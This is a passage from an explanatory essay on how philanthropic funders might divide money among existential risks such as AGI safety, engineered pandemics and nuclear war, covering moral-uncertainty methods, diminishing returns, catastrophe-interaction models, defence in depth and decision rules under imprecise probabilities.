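- u_i(*a*) is the score of option *a* on view *i*, as before.
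- d_i is the score on that view at the disagreement point, which is what would happen if the negotiation failed.
- p_i is the credence in the view, which acts as its bargaining power.
- Π means that the results for all the views are multiplied together.

Suppose the disagreement point is the lowest score on each view (10, 2 and 10). Giving everything to AGI safety then has a Nash product of zero, because the knowledge view gains nothing. Dividing the money 50–30–20 by credence gives a product of about 28.9. The product is highest, at about 29.9, when 80% goes to AGI safety and 20% to archives. Biosecurity gets nothing because AGI safety also scores fairly high on the present view, and money for archives does far more on the knowledge view than anything else would.

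Multiplying all the scores on one view by a constant does not change which option wins, so the funder needs no exchange rate between views. She can also split a view into identical copies without changing the result, because the copies' exponents add up to the original exponent.

But the method needs a disagreement point, which is the outcome if the moral views fail to agree. Moral views don't negotiate, so there is no fact about what that outcome would be. If the disagreement point is the division by credence, the funder has to keep that division, because no other division is better on one view without being worse on another. The choice of disagreement point therefore determines whether biosecurity gets 30% of the budget or nothing.

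The answer can also depend on how a person groups her decisions. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She has 50% credence in a utilitarian view that slightly favours killing and strongly favours reducing extinction risk, and 50% in a common-sense view that strongly opposes killing and slightly favours giving to homeless people. If she applies the bargaining method to each choice separately, she should flip a fair coin for each. If she applies it to both together, she should let the two die and fund the reduction of extinction risk, because each choice then follows the view with the stronger preference about it.

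The second answer is much more sensible. A foundation could get similar benefits by planning a year's grants together instead of one at a time, but next year's grants are also related to this year's, and nobody can plan every decision at once. Expected choiceworthiness avoids this problem if the decisions are independent according to every view.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also point out that the method does not distinguish between dividing a budget and gambling with it. It rates an 80–20 division the same as a lottery with an 80% chance of giving everything to AGI safety and a 20% chance of giving everything to archives. Most people who want to divide their donations would not be equally happy with the lottery. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a form of expected choiceworthiness with normalised scores, but in the later published version they consider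 it an open question which method is better.

### Giving each view its own share

The funder could instead divide the budget among the views by credence and spend each share on the project that scores highest on that view. AGI safety then gets 50%, biosecurity 30% and archives 20%. Dividing the future view's scores by ten makes no difference, because the same project still scores highest on that view.

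Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant's *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* observes that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, although no existing theory of moral uncertainty supported it. Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) explores one possible justification. He imagines that each moral theory has an agent, who receives a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in that theory. The agents can then bargain. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a donor with 60% credence in a view that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours the future. Neither view ranks a gamble above a certain donation of the same expected size, so neither gives her a reason to hold a lottery instead of dividing the money.

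Dividing the budget by credence ignores the stakes, as does following the most credible view. The archives get 20% whether the knowledge view implies that they are slightly better than biosecurity or a thousand times better. A defender can reply that this prevents a view with little credence from taking over the whole budget. However, a fixed division could also leave both sides worse off.

Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, explains how this can happen when a foundation gives each cause the same amount every year. For example:

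- In the first year, the best unfunded AGI safety project would achieve 10 units of progress per million dollars, while the least effective biosecurity project that gets funded achieves only 2.
- In the second year, the best unfunded biosecurity project would achieve 6 units per million, while the least effective AGI safety project that gets funded achieves only 4.

If the foundation moved a million dollars to AGI safety in the first year and a million to biosecurity in the second, AGI safety would gain 10 − 4 = 6 units and biosecurity would gain 6 − 2 = 4. Both causes would do better, whatever the relative value of their units.

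Allowing trades between the views' budgets could fix this. Sempere agrees, but objects that the terms would depend on arbitrary things, such as which side negotiated better. He would prefer funders to estimate directly how much they value progress in each area. But he admits that such estimates are very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future, so a funder may not be able to tell when a beneficial trade is available.

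### Rethink Priorities' moral parliament

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built an online tool that lets users fill a parliament with delegates and compare several of these methods. The tool describes each moral worldview by its attitude to risk and by the weight, from 0 to 1, it gives to different beneficiaries, to present and future individuals, to creating good things and preventing bad ones, and to different kinds of value, such as pleasure and justice. Its Kantian worldview, for instance, gives full weight to humans and none to other animals.

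Users can choose from 19 imaginary charity projects. Each has a profile showing the share of its benefits in each category, how much good it would do if it succeeded, and how likely it is to fail or backfire. If 90% of a project's benefits go to humans and 10% to birds and mammals, the Kantian counts only the 90%. The tool combines the weights with these profiles to score every project on every worldview, and the user then picks a method for turning the scores into a budget.

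To model the effective altruism movement, the team used a 2019 survey in which about 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism. Two thirds of the delegates were therefore utilitarians, a quarter of whom cared only about reducing suffering. The parliament divided money among three projects on global health and development, three on animal welfare and three on global catastrophic risks:

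| Method | Resulting allocation |
|---|---|
| Following the most credible worldview | Strongly favours catastrophic risk projects |
| Maximising expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Everything to shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Some money for every area, but little for standard global health projects |
| Nash bargaining, or a share of the budget for each worldview | The widest spread of projects |

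The delegates were the same each time, so the differences come from the method alone. Ranked-choice voting could not have spread the money across projects, because in the tool it always selects a single project. The team assumed that extra money for a project does less and less good, which favours spreading, but found the same general pattern without this assumption.

The results depended on factual assumptions as well as values. The team tested an imaginary charity called the Cassandra Fund, which campaigns for laws against existential threats. It did badly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting in a parliament that represented all the worldviews equally. When the team assumed the fund would do ten times as much good, it did well under the first two methods but still not under approval voting. The change made no difference to delegates who cared only about people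 alive now.

These results are better evidence about the methods than about which causes deserve money. The team invented the projects, and it chose the default estimates of how much good they would do partly so that each worldview would rank them in an intuitive order. The survey also asked which moral view people identified with most, not how confident they were in it. Some views fit the tool poorly. A Kantian, for example, may care more about whether an action is permissible than about how much value it produces.

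### Worldview diversification at Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, a large American funder known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has practised worldview diversification since at least 2016. It defines a worldview as a set of debatable beliefs about what matters and how to do good. Its *Worldview Diversification* lists four. Three focus respectively on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, and scientific and technological progress, and the fourth extends moral concern to animals. The organisation divides its resources among them because it finds several plausible and none clearly best.

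A lot can depend on the choice of worldview. In 2016, for example, Open Philanthropy estimated that the best global health charity could save a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns to free hens from cages achieved the equivalent of a year of hen life for about one cent. By these estimates, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, 100 times as much if it matters a hundredth as much, and no good if hens don't matter at all.

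Coefficient Giving's main argument for working in several areas is that worldviews like these may have no common scale, so there is no neutral way to choose between them. It accepts that this is controversial, and gives other reasons that don't depend on it. Each area eventually runs out of excellent projects. Working in several also makes it easier to change direction, lets staff apply lessons from one area to another, and helps recruit people with different values. The organisation adds that a small donor, or one confident in a single worldview, may reasonably choose just one area.

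In 2016, Open Philanthropy also offered an argument from fairness. If people with different values made an agreement before they knew which of them would be rich, they might all accept that whoever ended up with most of the money should give some to the others' causes. The rich person would lose a little, because her own cause would already have plenty of money, while the others would gain a great deal. This is a good argument for a foundation that wants to respect other people's values, but it is weaker for a funder who is only unsure of her own, since she has no one else to be fair to.

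The argument from the lack of a common scale fits a pluralist better than someone who thinks one worldview is correct but doesn't know which. Coefficient Giving appeals to both pluralism and this kind of uncertainty. Its worldviews also combine moral values with beliefs about facts and strategy. Supporters of global health and of scientific progress might agree about what matters and disagree only about how to achieve it, in which case evidence could settle the dispute.

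Coefficient Giving has no precise formula for dividing money between worldviews, and says it generally goes by how credible each one seems overall. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including $157 million for technical AI safety, up from $46 million the year before. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, reports that Coefficient Giving has set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026.

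The letter also says that the organisation has historically tried to equalise the good done by the last dollar "within and sometimes across cause areas", moving money whenever it would do more good in another area. This is close to what Sempere recommends, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that worldviews have no common scale. A funder can't tell whether a dollar does more good for hens or for people without some view of how much each matters. The letter says that some decisions still require moving money from one worldview to another, although growing budgets should let staff pay less attention to such trade-offs.

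Other critics want those judgements stated openly. The forum post *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* argues that most of the money for near-term causes should go to animals, and asks Coefficient Giving to state exactly how much more it values a unit of human welfare than a unit of animal welfare. Coefficient Giving could answer that no such number exists, but it would still have to decide how to divide its money between humans and animals. On the 2016 estimates, a million dollars could buy either 10,000 years of human life or the equivalent of 100 million years of hen life.

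## When is it better to spread effort over several risks?

Someone with only one value can still have good reasons to divide her money. Suppose a funder cares only about whether humanity survives, and has to choose between AGI safety and biosecurity. Her choice depends largely on how much the next dollar would achieve after she has spent a lot.

### Diminishing returns and equal margins

If returns are constant, she should concentrate her spending on one risk. Suppose each unit of money lowers the risk from AGI by 0.5 percentage points and the risk from pandemics by 0.2, however much she has already spent. Ten units spent on AGI remove 5 points of risk, and each unit she moves to pandemics lowers that reduction by 0.3 points. Weitzman's best plan for Noah was extreme partly because he also assumed constant costs.

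But returns usually diminish, because a field has only so many excellent projects and researchers. Suppose the risk is 10% from AGI and 3% from pandemics, and that spending *x* units on either multiplies that risk by exp(−*x*/5). Each unit then removes about 18% of the remaining risk. The first unit would lower the AGI risk by 1.8 percentage points but the pandemic risk by only 0.5, so the funder should start with AGI. After six units, the AGI risk has also fallen to 3%, so she should divide the remaining four units equally. She ends up spending about 8 on AGI and 2 on pandemics.

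| AGI / pandemics | AGI risk left | Pandemic risk left | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10 / 0** | 1.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| **8 / 2** | 2.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| **5 / 5** | 3.7% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

The sum counts twice the chance that both catastrophes happen, but correcting for this does not change the best split. That split is only slightly better than putting all effort into AGI risk.

This is the equal-margin rule, under which we move money between risks until the last unit does the same amount of good in each. The two risks end up equal here only because money works equally well on both. If spending on pandemics multiplied the risk by exp(−*x*/2) instead, the best split would be about 7.6 for AGI and 2.4 for pandemics, leaving an AGI risk of 2.2% and a pandemic risk of 0.9%.

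The best split also depends on the original size of each risk. With the first curve, if the pandemic risk is 10%, the funder should spend 5 units on each risk. If it is 0.3%, she should spend all 10 on AGI, because the AGI risk would still be 1.4% afterwards. Published estimates for engineered pandemics support both approaches: Ord's 3.3% favours spreading, and the superforecasters' 0.01% favours concentrating. A funder who can't narrow this range needs some way to choose without probabilities.

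The rule applies to everyone's spending combined. A donor with a hundredth of a unit barely affects the returns, so she should give all of it to whichever risk other people have most neglected. If they have already spent ten units on AGI and none on pandemics, her money does more than twice as much good on pandemics as on AGI.

### Projects that are worth doing only separately

So far, the funder has been able to work out the benefit of spending on each risk separately. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that this can go wrong when the projects are large compared with the whole economy.

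In the simplest example, consumption is 1 today, and two disasters are certain to strike later unless averted, each halving consumption at that time. Society can avert either one by giving up 35% of its consumption both now and later. Welfare in each period is −1 divided by consumption, so a sacrifice lowers welfare more when people are already poor.

- Avert neither: −(1/1 + 1/0.25) = −5
- Avert one: −(1/0.65 + 1/0.325) = −4.62
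- Avert both: −(1/0.4225 + 1/0.4225) = −4.73

Society would be willing to give up as much as 40% of its consumption to avert either disaster on its own, so averting each one passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But society does best by averting only one, because paying to avert the first leaves people poorer, and averting the second would then cost them more than it is worth.

The full model has several kinds of catastrophe. Each kind strikes at random with a known average frequency, and each strike permanently removes a random share of consumption. Society can eliminate a kind by paying a permanent tax. It should choose the set of catastrophes that makes this ratio as large as possible:

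(1 + Σ B_i) / Π (1 + K_i)

- B_i = (1 − w_i)^(1−η) − 1 is the benefit of eliminating catastrophe *i*, where w_i is the largest share of consumption society would give up to do so.
- K_i = (1 − τ_i)^(1−η) − 1 is the cost, where τ_i is the tax that pays for it.
- η is the degree of risk aversion, which is above 1 here. The higher it is, the more a loss hurts people who are already poor.

The benefits add up, while the costs multiply. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, the first of three catastrophes has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, and each of the others has a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25:

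| Catastrophes averted | Ratio |
|---|---|
| First only | 2 / 1.5 = 1.33 |
| First and second | 2.6 / 1.875 = 1.39 |
| All three | 3.2 / 2.34 = 1.37 |
| Second and third | 2.2 / 1.56 = 1.41 |

If society could avert only one catastrophe, it should choose the first. But a government that started with the first and added projects one at a time would stop at 1.39 and miss the best plan, which does not avert the first catastrophe.

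Martin and Pindyck also tried the method on seven disasters, using what they call very rough numbers. With η at 2, society should avert a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With η at 4, it should avert a climate catastrophe, which is rare but very damaging, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. In both cases, the benefit of averting each excluded disaster is greater than the cost of averting it.

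Society can also reduce a risk without eliminating it. If two small reductions cost as much as one large reduction with the same total effect, the best plan normally eliminates some catastrophes, ignores others and partly reduces at most one. If the first steps are almost free and the last ones prohibitively expensive, the best plan reduces every risk to some extent. Diminishing returns therefore favour spreading effort in this model too.

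A foundation can mostly ignore the effect of its spending on the economy, since a billion dollars is about 0.001 per cent of world output, but a government considering a long worldwide halt to AI development could not. The model also fits extinction poorly. When η is above 1, welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so any chance of losing everything would outweigh all other costs. Martin and Pindyck convert deaths into equivalent losses of consumption, which is reasonable for a disaster that most people survive.

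### When other risks make prevention less valuable

In the two-disaster example, the second disaster makes averting the first more valuable. Society would give up 40% of its consumption to avert one of them, but only 33% if the other did not exist, because people made poorer by one disaster have more to lose from another.

Extinction risks affect each other in the opposite way. Removing one is less valuable while another remains, because the people saved may still die in the other catastrophe. Suppose two threats each have an independent 50% chance of killing everyone. Removing the first raises the chance of survival from 25% to 50%. If the second threat did not exist, removing the first would raise the chance from 50% to 100%.

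Thorstad uses this point in *High risk, low reward* to challenge the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. He starts from a model by Ord in which every century of human existence is worth *v* and carries the same probability *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

V = v(1 − r) / r

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

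Now suppose that an action reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f* but cannot affect later risks. The chance of extinction this century falls by *fr*. Surviving the century is worth *v*/*r*, which includes this century and everything expected to follow. The action is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. Halving the risk is worth half the value of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 2%.

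If the action instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is less valuable when the total risk is high. Removing *a* points is worth *av*/*r*, so removing 0.1 points is worth 0.5*v* when the total risk is 0.2% per century, but only 0.005*v* when it is 20%. Since *r* includes every source of extinction, a high risk from pandemics makes a given reduction in AGI risk less valuable, and vice versa.

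Thorstad tests whether more optimistic assumptions change this. If the value of later centuries grows in proportion to their distance from this one, reducing a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 0.5*v* instead of 0.1*v*. Even if it grows with the square of that distance, the same reduction is worth only 4.5*v*.

The best reply, he thinks, is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which says that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. If the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries and the risk afterwards is r_l, the action is worth

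fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − r_l) / r_l

The first term covers the dangerous period and is always less than *v*. The second multiplies the reduction in this century's risk by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, and then by the value of the safe future. The table shows what it is worth to reduce this century's risk by a tenth when that risk is 20%:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
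|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| **0.1%** | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| **0.01%** | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

The value is high only if the period of danger is short and the safety afterwards nearly complete, and Thorstad doubts both. People who think risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would reduce risk so sharply. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad replies that this works better for dangers caused by consumption, such as climate change, than for dangers caused by technology, because safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, a system built to deflect asteroids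 could also be used to send one towards the Earth.

In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) corrects three errors in existing calculations of the value of reducing existential risk. One is ignoring the risk that something else will kill everyone. He concludes that the value is well below leading estimates.

Defenders of the higher estimates reply that misaligned AGI may be a danger humanity faces only once, unlike nuclear war, which remains possible every year. Safe AGI might also control the other risks, and people living around many stars would be hard to wipe out. Defenders don't have to be sure of this. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%, and a 90% chance to a permanent risk of 20%. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 0.1 × 160*v* + 0.9 × 0.1*v* ≈ 16*v*, or about 160 times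 as much as if they were certain that the risk would stay high.

This is a strong reply to the claim that high risk makes prevention unimportant, but it makes the case for prevention depend on a particular route to lasting safety. Anyone who doubts that AGI or space settlement could provide that safety will find the case much weaker. Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils because it raises too many questions for a single paper.

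In a related economics paper, *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, which gives them less incentive to invest in avoiding it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) nevertheless finds that society invests far too little in AI safety. In its model, a planner acting for everyone's benefit would accept a single, immediate risk of extinction from AI only if that risk were below 0.28%.

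In Thorstad's simple model, removing a percentage point of extinction risk from AGI is worth exactly as much as removing one from pandemics, however high the total risk is. High background risk weakens the case for working on either threat rather than on alternatives such as reducing poverty, but it matters less to a funder who has already decided to work on extinction. It changes how the threats rank against each other only if work on one of them also affects how dangerous later centuries will be, as AGI safety work might.

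### How the risks affect one another

A funder who scores each threat separately will miss the effects of one threat on another. AGI, for example, could make pandemics more likely by helping people design pathogens, or less likely by speeding up vaccine development. It could make nuclear war more likely by helping one side find the other's missiles, or less likely by improving the checks on false alarms.

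Suppose an AI project lowers the risk from AGI by 0.20 points, and a biosecurity project of equal cost lowers the risk from pandemics by 0.25 points. The biosecurity project is better if each project affects only its own risk. But if the AI project also stops models from helping to make pathogens, and so lowers the pandemic risk by 0.10 points, its total reduction is 0.30 points and it is the better choice. If it instead spread knowledge that raised the pandemic risk by 0.10 points, its net reduction would be only 0.10 points.

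These links can also affect how soon AGI should arrive. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and nuclear war add up to about 3.4% over a century. If that risk is spread evenly and safe AGI would remove both dangers at once, delaying it by ten years would add about 0.34 percentage points of risk. A person who cared only about existential risk should then accept the delay if it lowered Ord's 10% risk from AI to less than about 9.66%. The added risk from delay is probably smaller than this, because even safe AGI might take years to make pandemics and war much less likely.

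When one policy works against several threats, a funder should count all the benefits against a single cost. Martin and Pindyck suggest that measures against nuclear terrorism may also help to prevent bioterrorism. On their rough figures, with η at 2, eliminating nuclear terrorism has a benefit of 0.095 and eliminating bioterrorism has a benefit of 0.049, each at a cost of 0.031. A single programme that did both for 0.031 would have a benefit of 0.144, making it a much better project than either alone.

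### Defence in depth

Instead of asking which threat to work on, a funder can ask at what stage to stop it. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The probability that a threat causes extinction is

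p = c × g × e

- *c* is the probability that it causes a catastrophe.
- *g* is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, if it occurs.
- *e* is the probability that the global catastrophe causes extinction, if it gets that far.

Suppose these are 10%, 20% and 5%, so that *p* is 0.1%. Halving any one of them halves *p*, but this means cutting *g* by 10 percentage points and *e* by only 2.5. A funder should ask which probability she can halve most cheaply. After a large asteroid strikes, for example, almost nothing could keep the damage from becoming global, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. If all three layers have a reasonable chance of working and the budget is large enough, diminishing returns favour spending something on each.

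Some layers also protect against several threats. Shelters with their own food could help people survive a pandemic or a nuclear winter, although isolated peoples and submarine crews already provide part of this protection. Shelters would do less against a hostile AGI because, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note, an agent trying to kill everyone may anticipate plans for survival. Prevention therefore matters more for misaligned AGI than for most other threats.

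Other events weaken many defences at once without threatening extinction themselves. A regional war could end the cooperation that governments need to contain a pandemic. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack elsewhere had forced planes to divert to the airport, and the congestion prevented them from using their normal taxiing routes.

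Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates gives the chance that all of them fail only if each rate assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. Suppose three safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If they always fail together, the figure is 10%, and two of the safeguards add nothing. If a single hidden flaw disables all three 5% of the time, and they otherwise fail independently just often enough for each to reach 10%, they fail together about 5% of the time. That is about fifty times as often as in the independent case, even though each safeguard tested alone would show the same 10% failure rate.

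*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this to AI safety techniques, arguing that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it fails more often. Suppose one safeguard fails 10% of the time. If a second also fails 10% of the time, but always together with the first, the chance that both fail is still 10%. If the second instead fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, that chance falls to 3%. Five AI safety grants could therefore all fail together if every project relied on a model reporting its reasoning honestly.

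### What funders actually spend

The available totals mostly describe what funders give, and they are hard to divide by risk:

| Funder or programme | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $157 million | Technical AI safety |
| The Alignment Project, total by February 2026 | Over £27 million | Independent research on AI alignment |
| OpenAI Foundation, planned for 2026 | At least $1 billion | Life sciences, jobs, community programmes and AI resilience |

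Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* describes the Alignment Project, created by the UK AI Security Institute, as one of the largest funds for independent AI safety research. The OpenAI Foundation's budget is much larger, but only part of it concerns existential risk. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), its AI resilience programme covers model safety, protecting young users, and preparing for natural and AI-enabled biological threats. Some of that money could reasonably count as spending on either AI or pandemics.

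Other money does not appear in such totals. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that AI safety money is going into US elections. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, gave more than $600 million in the 2025 fiscal year, though the largest share of their giving so far has gone to global health.

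We can judge the pattern by applying the equal-margin rule to the published estimates. Suppose a funder has ten units to divide among AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and spending *x* units on any of these risks multiplies it by exp(−*x*/5). On Ord's estimates, she should spend nearly 8 units on AI, just over 2 on pandemics and nothing on nuclear war. On the superforecasters' estimates, she should spend about 9 on AI, 1 on nuclear war and nothing on pandemics. Both sets of estimates support putting AI first, which is consistent with the rapid growth in AI safety funding, but the estimates differ on whether the rest should go to pandemics or nuclear war. Real returns are also unlikely to follow the same curve for every threat.

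The spending does not look like the result of any such calculation. Under the equal-margin rule, money should move towards a risk when that risk grows or a major funder leaves. But the MacArthur Foundation stopped funding work on nuclear peace after nuclear risk had, in Ord's view, risen. Unless others replaced that money, an extra dollar for nuclear work probably does more good now than it did before. Coefficient Giving tries to equalise the good done by its last dollar in each area it funds, but one foundation can't do this for the whole field.

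The amounts also depend on which donors happen to be rich. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion in March 2026. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of AI safety money depends on AI companies listing on the stock market. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that other major funders also have much of their wealth tied to AI, and asks how likely the leading companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One commenter guessed the chance was above 10%.

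Another comment suggested that this might not matter much, because AI safety money would be less valuable if AI progress had stalled. That may be true of AI safety, but some of the same donors also fund work on pandemics, and a fall in AI share prices would not make a pandemic less likely.

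## How should one choose when the probabilities are unknown?

A funder who knows how quickly her returns diminish still needs to know which danger is larger. The published estimates for engineered pandemics differ by a factor of more than 300, and she may have no good reason to prefer one estimate to another. She could make a best guess and maximise expected value, or she could use one of the rules that decision theorists have proposed for people who have only a range of probabilities, or none at all.

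### One budget, five rules

Suppose the funder can spend her whole budget on AGI safety, spend it all on pandemics, or split it. She doesn't know whether misaligned AGI or an engineered pandemic is the main danger this century. The table gives hypothetical figures for how many percentage points each choice would add to humanity's chance of survival.

| | AGI is the main danger | Pandemics are the main danger |
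|---|---|---|
| **AGI safety** | 8 | 0 |
| **Pandemics** | 1 | 4 |
| **Split** | 5 | 2.5 |

The split does slightly better than the average of the other two options (4.5 and 2) because returns diminish.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe how decision theory approaches such a problem. The decision-maker lists her options and the possible states of the world, and gives a value to each combination. She then rejects any option that another one weakly dominates, and chooses among the rest. Nearly all researchers accept rejecting dominated options, but there is no single best way to choose among those that remain. In this table, she can't reject any option, because none is at least as good as another in both columns.

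If *p* is the probability that AGI is the main danger, the expected gains are:

- AGI safety: 8*p*
- Pandemics: *p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 3*p*
- Split: 5*p* + 2.5(1 − *p*) = 2.5 + 2.5*p*

The best option is pandemics if *p* is below about 0.27, the split if *p* is between 0.27 and 0.45, and AGI safety if *p* is higher. Someone who puts *p* at 0.4 should therefore split the money, and someone who puts it at 0.5 should give everything to AGI safety. Two careful people could easily differ by that much after reading the same evidence.

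Now suppose the funder can say only that *p* is between 0.1 and 0.7. Imprecise probabilities are ranges like this one, or sets of probabilities, used when the evidence does not support a single number. The usual motivation, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, is that the standard theory seems to credit people with much more definite attitudes than their evidence warrants.

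Sometimes the range follows from the data. Dominitz and Manski study surveys that some people don't answer. Suppose 80% of laboratories reply to a survey about accidental releases of pathogens, and 10% of those report one. The share of all laboratories that had a release could be as low as 8%, if none of those that didn't reply had one, or as high as 28%, if they all did. A larger survey won't narrow this range if a fifth of the laboratories still don't reply. An analyst could get a single figure of 10% by assuming that the missing laboratories are like the others, but laboratories that had a release may be less willing to answer. Dominitz and Manski call confidence based on such assumptions "incredible certitude". Nobody has comparable data for misaligned AGI, so the funder's range is a judgement about which probabilities are reasonable.

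Four rules use less than a single probability. In the formulas, w(*c*, *s*) is the value of option *c* in state *s*.

- **Maximin over outcomes** is the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, or the largest value of min_s w(*c*, *s*). The worst gains are 0 for AGI safety, 1 for pandemics and 2.5 for the split.
- **Maximin over probabilities** compares the lowest expected gains in the range. AGI safety and the split do worst when *p* is 0.1, and pandemics do worst when it is 0.7.
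- **Minimax regret** is the rule of choosing the option whose largest shortfall from the best available option is smallest. The regret of option *c* in state *s* is max_d w(*d*, *s*) − w(*c*, *s*), where *d* ranges over all the options. If AGI is the main danger, the best option gains 8 points, so the split has a regret of 3. If pandemics are, the best option gains 4 and the split has a regret of 1.5.
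- **The permissive rule**, which philosophers call Liberal, allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the range.

| Rule | AGI safety | Pandemics | Split | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected value if *p* = 0.4** | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 | Split |
| **Expected value if *p* = 0.5** | 4 | 2.5 | 3.75 | AGI safety |
| **Maximin over outcomes (worst gain)** | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | Split |
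| **Maximin over probabilities (lowest expected gain)** | 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.75 | Split |
| **Minimax regret (largest regret)** | 4 | 7 | 3 | Split |
| **Permissive rule (where each is best)** | *p* above 0.45 | *p* below 0.27 | *p* from 0.27 to 0.45 | Any of the three |

### Splitting without diminishing returns

The cautious rules give the funder a reason to spread her money even without diminishing returns. With constant returns, the split would gain only 4.5 points if AGI is the main danger and 2 if pandemics are. A funder with a precise probability would then never need to split. She should fund pandemic work if *p* is below 4/11, or about 0.36, and AGI safety if it is above. At exactly 4/11, all three options are equally good.

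The two maximin rules and minimax regret all still recommend the split. Its worst gain (2), lowest expected gain (2.25) and largest regret (3.5) are each better than those of the other two options. The split works as a hedge because some of the money is useful whichever danger turns out to be greater.

If the funder can divide her money in any proportion, the rules lead to different splits. With constant returns, both maximin rules put most of the money into pandemics and about 27% into AGI safety, a split that gains 2.9 points in either state. Minimax regret puts about 64% into AGI safety, so that in either state she falls at most about 2.5 points short of the best possible gain.

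Caution can also favour concentrating on one risk. Suppose the funder learns enough to narrow the probability to between 0.5 and 0.7. In the original table, the lowest expected gain is then 4 for AGI safety and 3.75 for the split, so maximin over probabilities favours funding only AGI safety.

### Objections to the cautious rules

Maximin over outcomes ignores how likely the worst case is. Suppose one project adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival in every state except a bizarre one, where it adds nothing, and another adds 0.1 points in every state. Maximin favours the second project even if the bizarre state has a one-in-a-million chance. If the funder applies the rule to final outcomes instead of gains, it cannot rank the options, because humanity might die out whatever she funds and so every option has the same worst case. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*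 (2025), a survey of models that combine the climate and the economy, similarly finds that maximin is often too conservative.

Maximin over probabilities is less extreme because the range can exclude absurdly high probabilities for the worst case. But only the ends of the range affect the choice. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) gives the example of two tax policies that do about equally well under the most optimistic assumptions about markets and equally badly under the most pessimistic. One of them does much better under moderate assumptions, which seems a good reason to choose it. A rule based only on the extremes ignores this advantage, and could even favour the other policy if that policy did slightly better in the worst case. The Hurwicz rule, which averages the best and worst cases using a weight for optimism, has the same problem.

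Minimax regret takes account of what the funder could have achieved in each state, so a tiny loss in the worst case can't outweigh a large gain elsewhere. However, like normalising the scores of moral views, it can make her decision depend on an option that she rejects. Suppose a crash programme on AGI would gain 10 points if AGI is the main danger, but would lose 1 point if pandemics are, because it would take staff away from biosecurity:

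| | Regret if AGI is the main danger | Regret if pandemics are | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AGI safety** | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| **Pandemics** | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| **Split** | 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| **Crash programme** | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The funder should now give everything to AGI safety instead of splitting it, although she has learned nothing new about either danger and rejects the crash programme. A defender could say that missing a larger opportunity is a real loss. But if regret depends on what was available, an applicant could change the funder's decision by submitting a proposal with no chance of winning.

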